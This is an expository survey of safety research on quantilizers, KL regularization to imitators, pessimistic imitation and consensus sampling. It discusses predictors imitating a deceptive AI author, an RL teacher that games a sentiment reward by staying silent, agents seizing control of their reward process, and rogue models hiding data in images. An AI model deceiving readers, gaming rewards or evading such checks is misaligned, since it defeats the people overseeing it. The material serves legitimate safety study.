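*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that selection can make a model dangerous even if it has no such errors and predicts its training data perfectly. Jermyn starts from what he calls a natural way to build a quantilizer, which is to prompt a language model to continue a text by a good person who wants to accomplish some task, draw about 1/q answers, and return the best. With a single draw, the result is roughly what a random good person would do, though the prompt also fits someone who only believes that they are good.

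As q falls, the selected answers come from less and less likely authors. In Jermyn's example, the model at first imitates a capable biologist who might well be alive today. With more draws, it imitates a biologist more capable than any who exists, or the same biologist having the best insight of a lifetime. Eventually it may imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a good and brilliant biologist. The answers become less like the actions of good people, which were the reason for trusting the base distribution, and the imitated authors become more powerful, so a bad one can do more damage. Jermyn also thinks the gain is small for the effort, since a thousand draws provide only about ten bits of selection, and suggests that a larger model trained for longer would be a better use of computing power.

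Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, extend this worry to predictors in general. They treat a language model as a predictor of what a data-collection process will record. Given part of a text, such a predictor must infer the circumstances most likely to have produced it. In their example, an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, while one from 2022 was almost certainly played by machines. Similarly, if the predictor is asked for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated one year from now, the most likely author might be a misaligned AI that published the "solution" to manipulate its readers.

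The training data need not contain any text by such an AI. A good predictor assigns some probability to one existing, and assigns more when it has to explain an output that people are unlikely to have written. The predictor need not be superhuman itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, and whose advice it would be unwise to follow.

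They offer one observation in support: GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, ended an article on the future of AI by stating that an AI writer had written it. This is weak evidence, because the model had been fine-tuned after its initial training, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI. It also answered "Sophia" when the request for the author's name came at the beginning of the article, and the researchers got different outputs when they repeated the test on a later day. The observation shows at most that a model can treat AI authorship as a possible explanation of a text.

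### A Bayesian example

The numbers in this example are invented. A predictor has learned from a collection of research reports. Leading experts wrote 1% of the reports, a deceptive AI wrote one in a million, and ordinary researchers wrote the rest. The AI can meet any standard, and the others meet each standard with the probabilities shown.

| Standard | Ordinary researcher | Leading expert | q | AI's share of passing reports |
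|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.0009% |
| Excellent | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.09% |
| Best in a decade | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
| Beyond all past human work | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 99.99% |

The quantilizer's cap holds in every row, with the AI's share exactly equal to its original one in a million divided by q. This is the bound from the previous pages, with the AI's share of the base distribution replacing ε. The difference is that a better model would reproduce that share more accurately rather than reduce it.

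The example also shows that the AI becomes the more likely author once the chance that a human would meet the standard falls below the AI's prior probability. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a floor, meaning that no request less likely than the predictor's prior probability of a malign superintelligence is safe. Their argument assumes that such an AI knows what the designers will ask for and can arrange to supply it. If it could do so only one time in a thousand, the floor would be a thousand times lower.

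The table depends heavily on the assumption that the AI always passes. When a designer draws samples and scores them, the model's *imitation* of an author has to pass, and a model may be unable to imitate an author more capable than itself. If its imitation of the AI were only as good as its imitation of an expert, the AI's share would never exceed about one in 10,000, the ratio of their prior probabilities. The argument behind the table is stronger for prompts, because a prompt that describes a brilliant report changes the likely author without testing whether the model can write brilliantly. The reader might then get a mediocre imitation of a manipulator. The argument would also be stronger if a deceptive author aimed at the scoring rule instead of at quality.

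In a short online comment, Carey modelled language models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. For a 20-token prompt in which each token had probability 0.1, q would be 10⁻²⁰ and the guarantee would be useless. This is correct as a worst case but greatly overstates the usual risk. Most prompts are improbable because they mention particular names, numbers and tasks, which are about equally improbable from any author. A prompt shifts probability toward a deceptive AI only to the extent that such an AI is more likely than a person to write it.

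### Asking for less at a time

The simplest response is to keep requests close to what people can do. In the example, a designer who asks for excellent reports gets an AI-written one only 0.09% of the time. Hubinger and colleagues recommend never asking for more than the model can deliver, because asking for more raises the probability of an AI author without improving the answer. They suggest ordering requests from most to least likely, measuring the quality of the answers, and stopping where quality stops improving.

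Small risks still add up, and over 1,000 independent requests for excellent reports, the chance that at least one report comes from the AI is about 60%. The risk accumulates because the predictor's own distribution includes the uncertainty about whether deceptive AIs are common. If only the designer were uncertain, the predictor would imitate deceptive AIs in nearly all of its answers or in almost none, and further requests would add little risk.

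A large project can sometimes be divided into parts. If it needs five excellent reports, requesting them separately carries a total risk of about 0.45%. Requesting a single author who wrote all five raises the AI's share to 91%, because an expert would succeed five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. Hubinger and colleagues therefore favour parallel requests and warn against feeding each answer into the next. Research that would take people a year is harder to attribute to them if it appears overnight.

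### Conditioning on who wrote the text

A designer can also specify the circumstances in which a text was written, such as a date before capable AI existed, a reliable website, or a world in which a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories. Hubinger and colleagues consider a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive, because AI progress would be slow for a long time afterwards. These details help in proportion to how much more often they accompany human writing than AI writing. Suppose every human report carries an early date and only 1% of the AI's reports carry a forged one. The AI's share then falls from 50% to about 1% for the best report in a decade, but only from 99.99% to 99% for work beyond anything people have done.

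The weakness is that a designer can supply only observations, not facts. A date, for example, is part of the text, so a capable deceiver could forge it. Including an implausible circumstance also makes the whole request less likely, which can defeat its purpose. If the model has learned that no nuclear war took place in 2020, it might treat a report of one as fiction, or as the work of something that had tampered with the record.

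Alternatively, the designer can try to ensure that any AI author is harmless. Suppose the example also includes a harmless AI that wrote one report in 10,000 and can meet every standard too. The deceptive AI's share then never exceeds 1%, however high the standard, because the harmless AI's reports are a hundred times as common. The danger therefore depends on the proportion of capable AI authors that are deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues see a circularity in relying on this, because predicting advanced AIs is safe only if those AIs are likely to be safe, so the method works mainly when it is least needed. Conditioning on safer ways of building AI could improve the odds, but the designer would have to know what those ways are.

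### Raising the demand in steps

A commenter on Jermyn's post proposed a gradual approach. The designer asks only for fairly good research, adds the answers to the model's training data, and repeats, so that what counts as fairly good rises over time. Jermyn agreed that this might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating an AI, and that it seemed better than asking for superhuman work directly. But he did not find it very comforting, since a continuous path could also lead from an average person to a dangerous system.

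In the exact Bayesian model, the steps bring no benefit. Six rounds of keeping the top tenth select the top millionth, and in the example the AI wrote nearly all of that. Any advantage has to come from something the model leaves out. People might inspect the answers between rounds and stop in time, or a real network might learn a general style of slightly better human research instead of merely reweighting the authors it already models. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that retraining on the model's own answers fills the training data with text that an AI actually wrote.

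### The source of the data and the strength of selection

Another commenter thought Jermyn had made the wrong comparison, because quantilizers were meant to be safer than agents that search freely for high-scoring actions, not than the generative model they sample from. The commenter expected the statistical trade-off between power and safety to matter little, and the main weakness to be a training distribution that was never safe.

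The risk is the dangerous share divided by q, so the formula gives both factors equal weight. But the commenter is right that the dangerous share is the more uncertain of the two, because the designer chooses q but usually doesn't know the dangerous share, and an estimate of it could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If the deceptive AI had written one report in 1,000 instead of one in a million, its share of the merely excellent reports would be 48%, not 0.09%. A designer who cannot vouch for the data therefore gains little from choosing q carefully.

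Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator taking control of its behaviour. Their conclusion is compatible with Jermyn's, because the danger he describes comes from selecting among the imitator's outputs. Plain imitation corresponds to q = 1, where the deceptive AI in the example writes one report in a million.

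## KL regularization to an imitator and proposed repairs

A model that imitates trusted people may be fairly safe, but it earns no more reward than they do. Engineers therefore train a reinforcement learner to earn more, using a KL penalty to limit how far it departs from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues argue that this limit gives little protection when the imitator is a Bayesian model of the people.

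### Two coins

Small values of KL(people‖imitator) and KL(policy‖imitator) put no limit on KL(policy‖people). Suppose a trusted coin, standing in for the people, never lands heads, while its imitator lands heads 1% of the time. Log loss barely penalizes this error, so KL(trusted‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the trusted coin, because it sometimes produces heads and the trusted coin never does. Lowering the imitator's probability of heads can make KL(trusted‖imitator) arbitrarily small, but KL(policy‖trusted) stays infinite as long as that probability is above zero.

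This example is mild because the policy lands heads only once in a hundred tosses. An optimizer that gained from heads would produce them more often. The paper's main theorem concerns how little KL divergence that can require.

### Reward maximization after an unprecedented event

Cohen and colleagues model the imitator as Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. It gives every computer program that could be generating the data a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. In a single long sequence of actions and observations, trusted humans choose the first k actions, and the agent chooses the rest under a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator.

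Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. An event E is any condition on the history, such as "the next action will probably send an email to the White House". Suppose E has just happened for the first time, and let V* be the highest expected utility the agent could get from this point on. For any target v below V*, some policy has an expected utility above v and a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

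Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d bits

Here U is the utility function, ξ(h) is the predictor's probability for the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for a search and some routine steps. The printed theorem divides by log 2, but converting to nats requires multiplying by it. This error makes the theorem's limit about twice as loose but does not affect the argument.

In words, once something simple happens for the first time, the agent can pursue its score almost optimally at a cost set mainly by how long it takes to describe the event and the goal. How careful the humans were does not enter the formula. The proof has five steps:

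1. Take any program that predicts human actions. Write a second program that behaves identically until E has happened, and from then on searches for a policy with expected utility above v.
2. The second program has to specify the goal, the event and when to stop searching, which adds at most Δ bits. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
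4. Repeat this for every program in the mixture. When E happens, the modified programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimizing policy gives it. The logarithm of the density ratio is at most Δ bits on every sequence, so its average, the KL divergence, is too.

The imitator must assign some probability to the hypothesis that a person acts normally until E and then optimizes U, because nothing in the data counts against it. Imitation adds no KL divergence, so the agent can imitate until a simple new event occurs and then use all the KL divergence it is allowed to optimize U.

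Step 5 limits the density ratio on every sequence, so the optimizing policy's max divergence from the imitator is also at most Δ bits. A quantilizer that starts from this imitator with q = 2^(−Δ) would therefore score at least as high on the proxy as that policy. A larger q still helps, because a quantilizer's cap restricts rare behaviour much more tightly than a KL limit of the same size does.

The theorem does not show that a near-optimal score is harmful. To argue that it can be, Cohen and colleagues consider an agent acting in the real world that can keep its reward near the maximum permanently only by taking control of the process that sets the reward. They also assume the agent is capable enough to find this strategy. The theorem would be much less worrying if safe policies could also earn near-maximal reward.

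They also show that limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence, even with a perfectly trusted base distribution. The best policy under a total variation limit raises the probability of optimal actions only. In the four-plan table, a policy with a limit of 0.1 could move a tenth of all probability from ordinary plans to the exploit, at an expected cost of about 100. A limit on KL divergence at least ensures that outcomes with zero probability under the base distribution stay impossible.

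### Why more data barely helps

The formula for Δ does not include k, the number of human actions. More experience matters only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "the clock has reached T", since arbitrarily late times can have very short descriptions.

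That result doesn't limit how long the agent has to wait, and the simplest future event could be extremely far away. Bounding the wait changes little, because the clock always reaches a new power of two before the agent's age doubles, and describing a power of two only requires its exponent. The exponent is about 20 at a million steps and about 40 at a trillion, which takes one more binary digit to write. A million times as much experience would therefore raise this part of the safe limit by roughly 0.7 nats.

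The term K(v·ξ(h)) is less clear. It measures the complexity of the number that determines when the search can stop. If the observations are partly random, ξ(h) shrinks exponentially as the history grows, and specifying even its approximate size can take a number of bits roughly equal to the logarithm of the history's length. Cohen and colleagues state that only K(E) changes with more data, although they note that patterns in the predictions could make K(v·ξ(h)) smaller. In an unfavourable case, the theorem's bound could grow logarithmically, which is slow but not slower than every computable function.

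### The teacher experiment

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model they described as nearly state of the art. A reinforcement learner wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Episodes lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base distribution for the KL limit.

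The usual method subtracts a fixed penalty per token, but the researchers could not tune it. Either the agent found a strategy whose high reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never started learning. They instead built a policy network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode, and gradually raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

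With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more of them. Much of the KL divergence came from the teacher's first few empty lines. After those, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which added divergence only once and fitted more turns into the episode. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not make that switch and was silent less consistently.

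GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by each side.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 20 against base model | 11.3 to 88.7 | 4.0 to 96.0 |
| Budget 10 against base model | 15.3 to 84.7 | 29.0 to 71.0 |
| Budget 20 against budget 10 | 17.7 to 82.3 | 14.3 to 85.7 |

A crude reward could make teaching worse even with a perfect base distribution, so the first column is weak evidence for the theory. The timing of the divergence is better evidence because it matches the proof, in which the policy diverges from the base distribution once to switch to a simple behaviour and diverges little afterwards. When the researchers doubled the episode to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget fixed, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20,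 although the budget per token had halved. They conclude that engineers should monitor the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

They also argue that the agents were further from people than from Mixtral. If an agent always produces a behaviour and its KL divergence from Mixtral is at most 10 nats, then Mixtral produces that behaviour with a probability of at least one in 22,000. They doubt that as many as one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student. This is a plausible guess about human conversations, but they did not measure it.

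The experiment does not test the argument's claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but that is not why it was simple. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to validate the theory directly, but they claim to have shown that an imitator tends not to rule out simple behaviour and that reinforcement learning can exploit this.

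### From Solomonoff induction to neural networks

Nobody trains language models by Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly. But Cohen and colleagues treat it as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so they see its failure as a warning about learning systems that become more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

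The reply makes the failure plausible but does not show that the theorem applies to neural networks. Step 1 requires the mixture to contain the modified version of every program in it. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent a person who becomes an optimizer after E, especially if it cannot plan well itself, and its training may give that possibility far less weight than 2^(−Δ). This objection is weaker for simple degenerate behaviour such as silence, which requires no planning and which Mixtral could already produce.

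The experiment seems to have no published replication, and direct criticism of the paper is mostly informal. In a LessWrong discussion of the work by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that staying close to what people would do fails when someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another thought that if we can infer from past rewards which future outcomes deserve reward, we can probably also infer from past behaviour what normal behaviour would be in those situations. A third disagreed, since a person could reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if the steps toward it were unlike anything that person would do.

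As the third commenter says, a goal can be easier to recognize than a method, but relying on this is risky. In the four-plan table, the exploit also reaches a state that the scoring rule rewards. Another comment compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. It suggested checking summaries of a text as well as its tokens, because a conversation made of strange steps that each add little to the KL penalty might look strange in summary, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

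Some engineers now train without the KL penalty, although a 2025 conference paper by Cohen and colleagues still described it as universal among leading language models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL term a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy without correcting it. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that KL penalties stabilized a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only by holding it so close to the reference policy that it could not improve, and that performance deteriorated rapidly when the reference was the original base model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that training did better without the penalty once the reward model was pessimistic.

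These results make the theorem less relevant to some current systems, but they do not make those systems safer. Training without a KL term lacks the explicit limit whose weakness the theorem shows, so any protection must come from the reward or other safeguards.

### Imitators that are too confident

A learned base can also fail in the opposite way, by being too certain in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) worked with simulated robots and trained a neural network on expert demonstrations to predict a normal distribution over actions in each state. The predicted variance collapsed almost to zero in states far from the demonstrations, where it should have grown.

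The KL divergence between two normal distributions with means μ and μ₀ includes the term

(μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²)

where σ₀ is the base distribution's standard deviation. If the two means differ by 0.5, this term is 0.5 nats when σ₀ is 0.5 and 1,250 nats when σ₀ is 0.01. The gradient that pulls the policy toward the base also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². Training therefore pushes hardest toward the base's average action in the very states where that action is only a guess.

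Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect of the base's variance by fixing its average actions at a level that earned 60% of the best possible return and changing only the variance. With smaller variances, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and returns fell or stopped improving. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because the base still pulled the policy toward bad guesses. Ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, did not fully prevent the collapse.

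Their remedy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. In a door-opening task, they gave every base the same average actions, which opened the door about 80% of the time. Policies trained with the networks' variances succeeded at most 20% of the time and then got worse, while the policy trained with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded nearly every time. The Gaussian process added little computation for small datasets. On a running task, one round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 data points, and 47 seconds instead of 12 with 15,000.

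This remedy, however, brings back the safety problem of the ideal Bayesian imitator. A wide distribution in unfamiliar states weakens the KL penalty there. Rudner and colleagues want this because it encourages exploration, which is useful in a simulator where a failed attempt does no harm. An agent that could cause irreversible damage needs a base that neither forces a bad guess nor permits almost anything. One way to provide this is to let the agent ask for help.

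### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, developed an imitator that does so. It keeps several models of the demonstrator and updates their weights by Bayes' rule as it sees more demonstrations. To choose an action, it follows three steps:

1. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
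2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. These probabilities add up to less than 1 when the models disagree. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose.

In the following invented example, model 1 has a weight of 0.9 and model 2 a weight of 0.1.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
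| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Good | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| Exploit | 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.10 |

If model 1 is correct, the demonstrator never writes the exploit. The ordinary Bayesian imitator still assigns it a probability of 0.005, which an optimizer could raise. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from that imitator can write it.

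Cohen and colleagues use this imitator as the base for KL regularization and prove a containment theorem. If the true demonstrator μ is among the kept models, then every policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator ν is also within b nats of μ. Because ν is the minimum over a set that includes μ, ν(x) ≤ μ(x) for every x. Lowering the base probabilities can only raise the density ratio, so KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ) for every policy π. The same inference is invalid for an ordinary imitator, as in the example of the two coins.

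The theorem requires μ to stay among the kept models. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of μ, this holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. When μ generates the data, the Bayesian mixture's probability for the data divided by μ's averages at most 1, and the chance that such a ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The weight of μ therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. If μ, the true demonstrator, starts with a weight of one in a billion and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, α has to be below 10⁻¹¹.

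Requests for help become less frequent, because the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite expected sum, which rules out asking at any fixed rate forever. But this does not limit the total number of requests. For example, a request probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator chose four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models and used α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left. The imitator queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the steps that called for a recommendation, which were about three-eighths of all steps. However,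 the candidate models were chosen to include the correct one.

Nobody knows how to efficiently approximate the minimum over all plausible models for a realistic system. An ensemble might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. Rudner and colleagues' results support this caution, because an ensemble's networks can all be overconfident in the same unfamiliar state.

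Disagreement also restricts what an agent can do alone. In the example, the imitator's actions have a total probability of 0.9. An agent that never asks for help over 100 such steps has a KL divergence of at least 100 × ln(1/0.9) ≈ 10.5 nats from the imitator. An agent with a budget of 10 nats would have to ask at some point. Cohen and colleagues accept that the method may limit superhuman ability, and they aim for decent superhuman performance without catastrophe.

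Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a related agent that does not have to resemble people most of the time. It maximizes expected reward but assigns some probability to a reward of −L, far below the true range of 0 to 1. After a long run of good rewards, it could therefore lose far more from a new scheme than it could gain. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or lower, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps, and that its optimizing policy never triggers a sufficiently simple new event before a mentor does. The proposal addresses the objection about tasks that people cannot do, but it does not cover harms that take a long program to describe, and the agent is an idealized Bayesian learner that no computer can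 run.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a repair that engineers can run on existing models. It requires k models that can produce outputs and calculate the probability of any given output. The designer assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm then makes up to R attempts:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
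2. Average the s lowest probabilities that the models give to y, and divide by the average of all k.
3. Return y with a probability equal to this fraction. Otherwise, try again.

If all R attempts fail, the algorithm abstains. For any set of unsafe outputs, the probability of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where a model's risk is its probability of producing an output in that set. In a single attempt, the fraction in step 2 cancels the probability of drawing y, so the algorithm returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is no more than the average over any s models, including the s safest. Over R attempts, the probability of returning an unsafe output is at most R times its value for a single attempt.

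Suppose two safe models write the exploit with probability 10⁻⁹ and a rogue model always writes it. With s = 2, the rogue model proposes the exploit in about a third of attempts, but the algorithm accepts only about three in a billion of those proposals. The probability of returning the exploit is therefore about 10⁻⁹ per attempt, as if the rogue model had no influence. This works without anyone having to recognize the exploit, which matters because some harms, such as a message hidden in an image, can be provably impossible to detect by inspecting the output.

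The risk bound holds whether or not the models agree, but the method's usefulness depends on their agreement. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. The designer would need R = 22 to bring this bound below 10%, and the risk could then be 22 times that of the safe models. The general bound on abstention also assumes that a majority of the models are safe.

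Low overlap is a serious obstacle for long texts, because small differences in style can make the overlap between models exponentially small. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even models trained by the same method had little overlap. They expect the approach to work better for constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. They also suggest training models to stay close to one small, trusted model.

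Their first experiment used 64-bit strings. One safe source sampled strings uniformly, another set each bit to 1 with probability 0.52, and an unsafe source hid a secret of up to 16 bits. They ran 20,000 trials for each setting. As the theory predicts, the algorithm suppressed longer secrets more strongly and abstained less often when allowed more attempts.

The second experiment used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B with 30 prompts. Two sources produced ordinary images, while the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned such an image, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

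These results are close to what the formula implies. The ordinary sources had the same distribution and the third source never overlapped with them, so each attempt should succeed half the time, and the expected abstention rates are 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%. This was an easy case, since real models from different developers would differ much more. With only 30 prompts, zero unsafe images is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check.

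### Comparison with the quantilizer's cap

Like a quantilizer, both repairs cap the probability of every output, but they set the cap relative to something other than a single learned base distribution.

| Method | Upper limit on the probability of each output | Main assumption | When the models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with a learned base | 1/q times the learned base's probability | The learned base rarely produces harm | One model, so no check |
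| Pessimistic imitator | The demonstrator's probability | The true demonstrator is among the kept models | Asks for help |
| Consensus sampling | R times the average over any s of the models | At least s models are safe | Abstains |

The two repairs are closely related. With s = 1 and R = 1, the probability that consensus sampling returns a given output is the lowest probability any model gives it, and it abstains with the remaining probability. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to a fixed list of models and to whole outputs. Larger values of s and R make it answer more often but require more of the models to be safe.

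Neither repair selects for reward, so a designer who wants better outputs still has to add an optimizer. KL regularization to the pessimistic imitator keeps the policy close to how the human demonstrators behave, but a KL penalty protects only weakly against rare harms. The containment theorem fully rules out only actions the demonstrator never takes.

Quantilizing the pessimistic imitator would give a stronger guarantee. Requests for help would take up the missing probability and rank below every action. As long as the true demonstrator stays among the kept models, ν(x) ≤ μ(x), so the quantilizer's probability for any action is at most μ(x)/q, and the expected cost of the agent's own actions is at most 1/q times the demonstrator's. Unlike the bound for an ordinary learned base, this one has no ε/q error term and doesn't require an upper limit on the cost. However, the models' disagreement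 accumulates over a long task. If the imitator's own actions have a total probability of 0.9 at each step, the total probability of completing the task without a request falls below 1% after 44 steps, so a 0.01-quantilizer over complete courses of action would have to include some that ask for help.

Quantilizing the output of consensus sampling multiplies the two caps. With R = 4 and q = 0.01, no output could be more than 400 times as likely as under the average of the safe models. But this cap is relative to the models, not to people. If every model had learned from the same data to write the exploit once in 10,000 plans, although people write it once in a billion, the models' agreement would make the error look safe. Models trained in different ways are less likely to share such an error, but their outputs also tend to overlap less.

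The limit for consensus sampling applies to a single prompt. If one unsafe output is enough to cause harm, the risk grows at most in proportion to the number of prompts. The risk of a harm spread over several outputs can grow faster, because the caps multiply. With R = 4, the combined cap over ten prompts is a factor of about a million. Kalai and colleagues also show that each response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits from the unsafe models, or 2.3 bits for R = 4, so leaking the 67-bit credit card number would take at least 29 responses.
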